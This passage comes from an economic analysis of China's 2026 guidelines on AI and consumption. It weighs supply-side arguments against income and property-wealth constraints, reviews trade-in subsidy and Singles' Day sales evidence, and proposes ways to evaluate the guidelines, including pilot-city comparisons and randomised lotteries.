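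### The dispute over supply and household demand

Economists disagree about whether policies like these can raise consumption much. Wang Xianqing, of the China Society of Commercial Economy, argues that they can, because new supply creates demand. In Economic Daily, Wang gave AI phones, connected cars and humanoid robots as examples, and said that digital upgrades to services such as housekeeping and elderly care would turn potential demand into purchases. The argument is most convincing for services. A daughter may be able to afford care for her father but not trust any of the carers she can find. If a platform's records helped her choose one, she would spend money that she now saves.

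The best evidence for this view is that sales of new products grew in a weak market. Xinhua's *China's consumer market continues expansion, services gain traction* (2026) reports that in the first ten months of 2026, sales of wearable smart devices rose by more than 70%, and sales of communication and information services by more than 10%. Some sales at unstaffed shops and membership warehouses also grew at double-digit rates. Total retail sales of consumer goods grew by only 1%. Households will buy new things even when they are cautious, but these figures don't show whether they spend more in total.

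Economists who doubt that new supply is enough say that low income growth, insecure jobs, falling home values and a weak safety net discourage households from spending. The International Monetary Fund's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) covers all four. Average pay in urban workplaces outside the private sector grew by 2.8% in 2024, far more slowly than a few years earlier. Youth unemployment was 16.5% in December 2025, and households were saving more of their income than before the pandemic.

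Property losses are large compared with any subsidy for a new device. More than 90% of Chinese households own a home, and by November 2025 second-hand homes had lost 20.8% of their value since 2021, according to an analysis by the bank ING cited in VnEconomy's *Người Trung Quốc dành tỷ trọng thu nhập cho y tế*. A flat worth 1 million yuan in 2021 would have lost 208,000 yuan, so a 500-yuan subsidy on a phone is unlikely to make the flat's owner feel as wealthy as before.

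Possible medical bills give people another reason to save, whatever the shops offer. Chinese public spending on health is about 3.5% of GDP, compared with an average of 7.2% in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, VnEconomy reports. Rural households spend 8.7% of their disposable income on health care.

IMF economists Garcia-Macia and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* that doubling rural social spending could raise consumption by a cumulative 2.4% of GDP over five years. Granting urban status to 200 million rural migrants could add another 0.6 percentage points to consumption's share of GDP, or roughly 900 billion yuan a year. Urban status depends on a family's household registration, or hukou, which affects the family's access to schools and health care in the city where it lives.

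According to Limen China, the IMF economists Yizhi Xu and Fan Zhang found that city households with urban registration save about seven percentage points less of their income than those with rural registration. On an annual income of 100,000 yuan, that means spending about 7,000 yuan more. The estimate accounts for pension coverage and other household characteristics, but migrants may also save more because they plan to build a house in their home village. Changing their registration might therefore raise their annual spending by less than 7,000 yuan.

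The doubters made their case both before and after the guidelines came out. Four days before, Krishna Srinivasan, head of the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, called China's fiscal support "quite limited in size and scope" (The Straits Times, *IMF urges China to deploy bigger fiscal stimulus*). In November, Wang Xiaosong, an economist at Renmin University, proposed 3 trillion yuan of extra central government spending, about 2% of GDP, with 1.2 trillion going to household income (Yu, 2026, *Economists Call for More Stimulus to Bolster Domestic Demand*).

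The two sides agree in part. The IMF also recommends spreading AI faster and opening service markets to more competition, mainly to raise productivity, and an official who believes in new products can also support better pensions. They differ over what holds back spending most, and the key question is where the money for a new product comes from. If a couple buys smart glasses for 2,000 yuan out of savings, consumption rises by 2,000 yuan. If they pay for the glasses by putting off buying a new washing machine at the same price, the glasses maker gains a sale but total consumption doesn't rise.

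One Chinese study, summarised by its researchers in the South China Morning Post letter *Data shows China’s trade-in scheme is successfully driving consumer spending*, offers some evidence on this. Using data from 23 provinces between March 2023 and December 2024, they found that subsidies for new goods raised urban household spending. The subsidies worked better in provinces whose economies were growing faster, and the researchers think this is because people there had steadier jobs and clearer expectations of income. If they are right, attractive offers raise spending mostly among people who already feel secure. That supports the doubters' view of what to fix first, although faster-growing provinces may also differ in other ways.

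### Phones, Singles' Day and the October figures

Sales figures from autumn 2026 support the supply side less clearly than they first seem to. In September, when phone makers launched many new models, larger retailers' sales of communications equipment rose 31.1% from a year earlier. Growth then fell to 6.5% in October, according to Xinhua. Yu (2026) explains in *China's Retail Sales Growth Slows to 0.4%, Missing Forecasts* that price rises had also pushed up the September figure.

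If the two months had equal sales a year earlier, their combined growth would be about 19%. That is only a little above the 16.5% for January to October, so the launches seem to have affected when people bought phones more than how many they bought. Higher prices also exaggerate the rise. If the average phone cost 10% more, for example, a 31.1% rise in sales value would mean only 19% more phones. Sales of communications equipment had already risen 20.9% in December 2025, according to Trading Economics' *China Retail Sales Growth Slows to 14-Month Low*. Similar growth in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the guidelines had changed anything.

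Singles' Day is harder to interpret because the promotions last for weeks and the big platforms no longer publish their total sales. The usual substitute is an estimate by the data company Syntun, which put sales growth at 2.4% for 7 to 31 October, as The Straits Times reported, and at 4.8% for the whole festival to 11 November, with total sales of 1.78 trillion yuan. Sales at the previous year's festival had grown by 14.2%, according to The Standard's *China's Singles Day sales rise 4.8pc to 1.78 trillion yuan*.

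It would be wrong to conclude from these figures that growth doubled in November. The early figure covers only conventional e-commerce platforms, as 程 (2026), in *第十八个“双11”*, makes clear, while the final one also includes instant delivery and group buying by neighbours. The breakdown in ABC Color's *Las ventas del Día del Soltero en China crecen un 4,8 %* (2026) allows a fairer comparison:

| Type of sale | Sales, 7 October–11 November | Change from a year earlier | Approximate change in yuan |
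|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional e-commerce | 1.68 trillion yuan | +3.7% | +60 billion |
| Instant delivery | 89.1 billion yuan | +33% | +22 billion |
| Neighbourhood group buying | 8.3 billion yuan | −7.4% | −0.7 billion |

On conventional platforms, sales growth rose from 2.4% in the early weeks to 3.7% for the whole festival, which implies about 6% for 1 to 11 November. Instant delivery from nearby shops made up only 5% of sales but more than a quarter of the growth. Some of these orders probably replaced a walk to the same shop, so they would add to online sales but not to consumption.

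The festival was the first big test for many shopping agents, but The Standard reports that it was unclear how much they contributed to sales. Syntun's figures can't show this, because they are model estimates based on public information and don't separate purchases made through an agent.

The guidelines came out on 19 October, so October's retail figures belong to the baseline and don't count for or against them. Retail sales of consumer goods rose by only 0.4% that month, to 4.65 trillion yuan. Economists surveyed by the news organisation Caixin had expected 0.9%. Car sales fell 21.4% after changes to the trade-in programme and to the purchase tax on new-energy vehicles. Without cars, retail sales rose 2.5%. The Mid-Autumn Festival was in September this year instead of October, which moved some purchases out of October.

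An evaluator should report retail sales with and without cars. If car sales merely stopped falling in 2027, the figure that includes cars could improve by a percentage point or more, and officials could easily credit AI with the gain.

### How large an effect would have to be

The effect of shopping agents on sales depends on the share of purchases that people make through them, *s*, and the fraction of those purchases that people would not otherwise have made, *a*. The proportional rise in sales is *sa* ÷ (1 − *sa*).

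For Douyin in October, *s* was about 5%, so 50 of every 1,000 yuan of sales came through chatbot links. If a tenth of those purchases were additional, 5 yuan would not have been spent without the chatbots. Sales would have been 995 yuan, so the chatbots raised them by about 0.5%. If half were additional, sales would have been 975 yuan, so the chatbots raised them by about 2.6%.

The result depends on *a*, which nobody has measured for Douyin. The 16.3% rise in Fang and colleagues' chatbot experiment suggests a rough value of 14%, the share of purchases that were additional (16.3 ÷ 116.3). At that value, Douyin's sales would rise by about 0.7%, or less if its sellers already answer questions promptly.

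The effect on the whole country's retail sales would also be smaller. Online sales of goods were 10.73 trillion yuan in the first ten months of 2026, about a quarter of the 41.65 trillion yuan of retail sales of consumer goods. If chatbots accounted for 5% of all online goods sales, total retail sales would rise by about 0.13% or 0.65% under the two assumptions. The rise would be smaller still if shoppers cut their spending elsewhere, for example if an additional purchase on Douyin replaced one from Taobao or a corner shop.

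A platform could measure *a* by switching off its chatbot for a random 1% of users for a month. To find the effect on consumption, researchers would also need data on those users' spending on other platforms and in shops, perhaps from a payment company that could match the records without revealing names.

Sales of new products are also small compared with total retail sales. Retail sales rose 1.1% to 37 trillion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, an increase of about 400 billion yuan (37 trillion − 37 trillion ÷ 1.011). Smart glasses sell for about 2,070 yuan on average, so people would have to buy about 193 million more pairs to add that much. Even an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth would require almost 18 million more pairs, about 19 times as many as people bought in the first half of the year. The market for AI toys is even smaller.

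A new technology is much more likely to affect the total if it changes a product that people already spend a lot on. Car sales came to almost 5 trillion yuan in 2025, based on the difference between the totals with and without cars in the National Bureau of Statistics' *Total Retail Sales of Consumer Goods in December 2025*. An 8% rise would add about 400 billion yuan over a year. AI might lead some drivers to replace their cars sooner, but changes in tax and subsidies could easily hide such an effect, as the fall in October shows.

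Extra household income could have an effect on the same scale. If households received 1.2 trillion yuan under Wang Xiaosong's proposal and spent a third of it on goods, retail sales of consumer goods would rise by 400 billion yuan. But the government would have to borrow the money, and households might save more than two-thirds of it if they expected the payments to stop.

### Did trade-in subsidies add spending or move it forward?

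The guidelines rely partly on the trade-in programme to spread AI phones and computers, so its record matters. Officials and researchers often divide sales by subsidies. In the first five months of 2025, for example, 54.3 billion yuan of subsidies went to new cars that sold for 557.4 billion yuan, according to an estimate in Caixin Global's *Trade-In Programs Spur Sales but Not Without Costs* (2025). That is more than 10 yuan of sales for each yuan of subsidy. But the ratio would be the same if every buyer had planned to buy the car anyway. It means only that the average subsidy was about 9.7% of the price. The ratio of 8.7 in the study of 23 provinces also compares sales with subsidies, so it is weaker evidence than the study's finding on household spending.

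In *China's Vehicle Trade-in Subsidy*, Dua asked people who had used the 2024 car subsidy what they would have done without it. About 44% of the trade-ins happened because of the subsidy, and the effect was larger among people on lower incomes. On average, the subsidy brought replacement forward by 1.2 years, so many of the trade-ins it caused were probably early purchases that reduced later sales. People may not know what they would have done, but the results suggest that an evaluator needs to follow sales for at least two or three years.

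Appliance sales show the same pattern. *Is Your Refrigerator Running?*, a study by the American research institute CSIS, reports that they rose by more than 38% in the last quarter of 2024 and concludes that such subsidies work only by bringing purchases forward. In December 2025, appliance sales were 18.7% lower than a year earlier. If December is typical of the quarter, sales that started at 100 rose to about 138 and then fell to about 112. They were still above their starting level, so the figures don't prove that the subsidy only brought purchases forward. But the programme was still running in late 2025, and without it sales might have fallen below 100.

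The bank Nomura (2025) argued that the programme creates no net new demand and that households may pay for subsidised goods by cutting other spending. Cheng, who sells air conditioners, told Reuters, "If people don't have money, those subsidies can't stimulate consumption" (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, *Does China's consumer subsidy scheme need a rethink?*).

Research on digital coupons is more encouraging. From 2020, Chinese cities issued coupons that took money off a bill above a set minimum, for example at a restaurant. *Consumer-Financed Fiscal Stimulus* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that spending rose by 3.1 to 3.3 yuan for each yuan the government paid. The increase did not come from people spending less in other categories, or less shortly before or after using the coupons. *Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons* (2025) similarly found that restaurant coupons raised restaurant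 spending and barely changed grocery spending.

These studies are better evidence of cause and effect than the sales ratios, but they cover small purchases. Someone who eats out this week may well do so again next week, whereas someone who buys a fridge won't need another for years. The evidence therefore supports coupons for services more than discounts on AI appliances, provided that researchers also check whether people shifted their purchases by several months.

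### Separating the guidelines from other policies

Several policies can often claim credit for the same sale. Suppose a shopper in Hangzhou bought an AI phone for 4,000 yuan in November 2026, after finding it through a chatbot, and used both a trade-in subsidy and a festival discount. Officials could count her purchase as a success for the trade-in programme, the June opinions on AI and consumption, the July opinions on retail and the October guidelines. Four reports would then claim a total of 16,000 yuan in sales from one phone. Xinhua's *Beyond China's shopping festival* (2026) reports that sales of subsidised smartphones on Tmall rose more than ninefold during the festival, but that figure doesn't separate the effects of the subsidy, the discounts and the AI.

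Wider economic policy was also changing. The Straits Times' *China's economy misses forecasts with across-the-board slowdown* (2026) reports that the government introduced mortgage subsidies and allowed more public borrowing in late September, and that further support could follow the annual economic conference in December. If retail sales pick up in 2027, a simple comparison with 2026 would attribute the effects of these policies to the guidelines.

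Comparing users of a technology with non-users doesn't solve the problem either. Merchants who let AI run their shops on AliExpress, Alibaba's platform for customers abroad, saw average daily sales rise by nearly 70% from a year earlier during the festival, according to 程. But ambitious merchants may be more likely both to use the AI and to advertise heavily. The sales would also count as exports, not Chinese consumption, because the customers are abroad.

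A comparison of early and late pilot cities would be more useful. The retail upgrade under measure 8 allows this because 38 cities began in 2025 and ministries invited a second group to apply in April 2026. Researchers would compare the change in each group's retail growth, which removes the effect of anything that influences both equally, such as a national subsidy. For example, if growth rose from 3% to 5% in the early cities and from 2% to 3% in the late ones, the estimated effect of the pilot would be one percentage point (two points minus one).

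This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Researchers should check this against several years of earlier data and use cities that applied for the second round as the comparison, since they are more like the first group than cities that never applied. Even then, they would be measuring only the effect of starting early, because the guidelines apply to the whole country and there is no unaffected city to compare.

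Total retail sales may also vary too much for this test. Suppose there are 38 cities in each group and their annual growth typically differs by four percentage points for unrelated reasons. Researchers would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.6 percentage points, which is more than twice the national growth rate in the first nine months of 2026. A gain of half a point would probably go undetected. Monthly data on individual shops or districts would help.

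A city can get a clearer answer about a particular tool by holding a lottery. If 3,200 small shops apply for a subsidised ordering system and the city can't serve them all at once, it could give the system to a random half and have the rest wait a year. If shops' sales growth typically varies by 20 percentage points, groups of about 1,600 would be enough to detect an average gain of two points. Unsold stock probably varies less than sales, so measuring the system's effect on it might take fewer shops.

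Both methods can still count a transfer of customers as growth. If the 1,600 shops with the system attract shoppers from those without it, the difference between the groups will look like extra consumption even when the city's residents spend no more. The city could guard against this by choosing whole neighbourhoods by lottery instead of individual shops, and recording sales in the streets just outside each neighbourhood.
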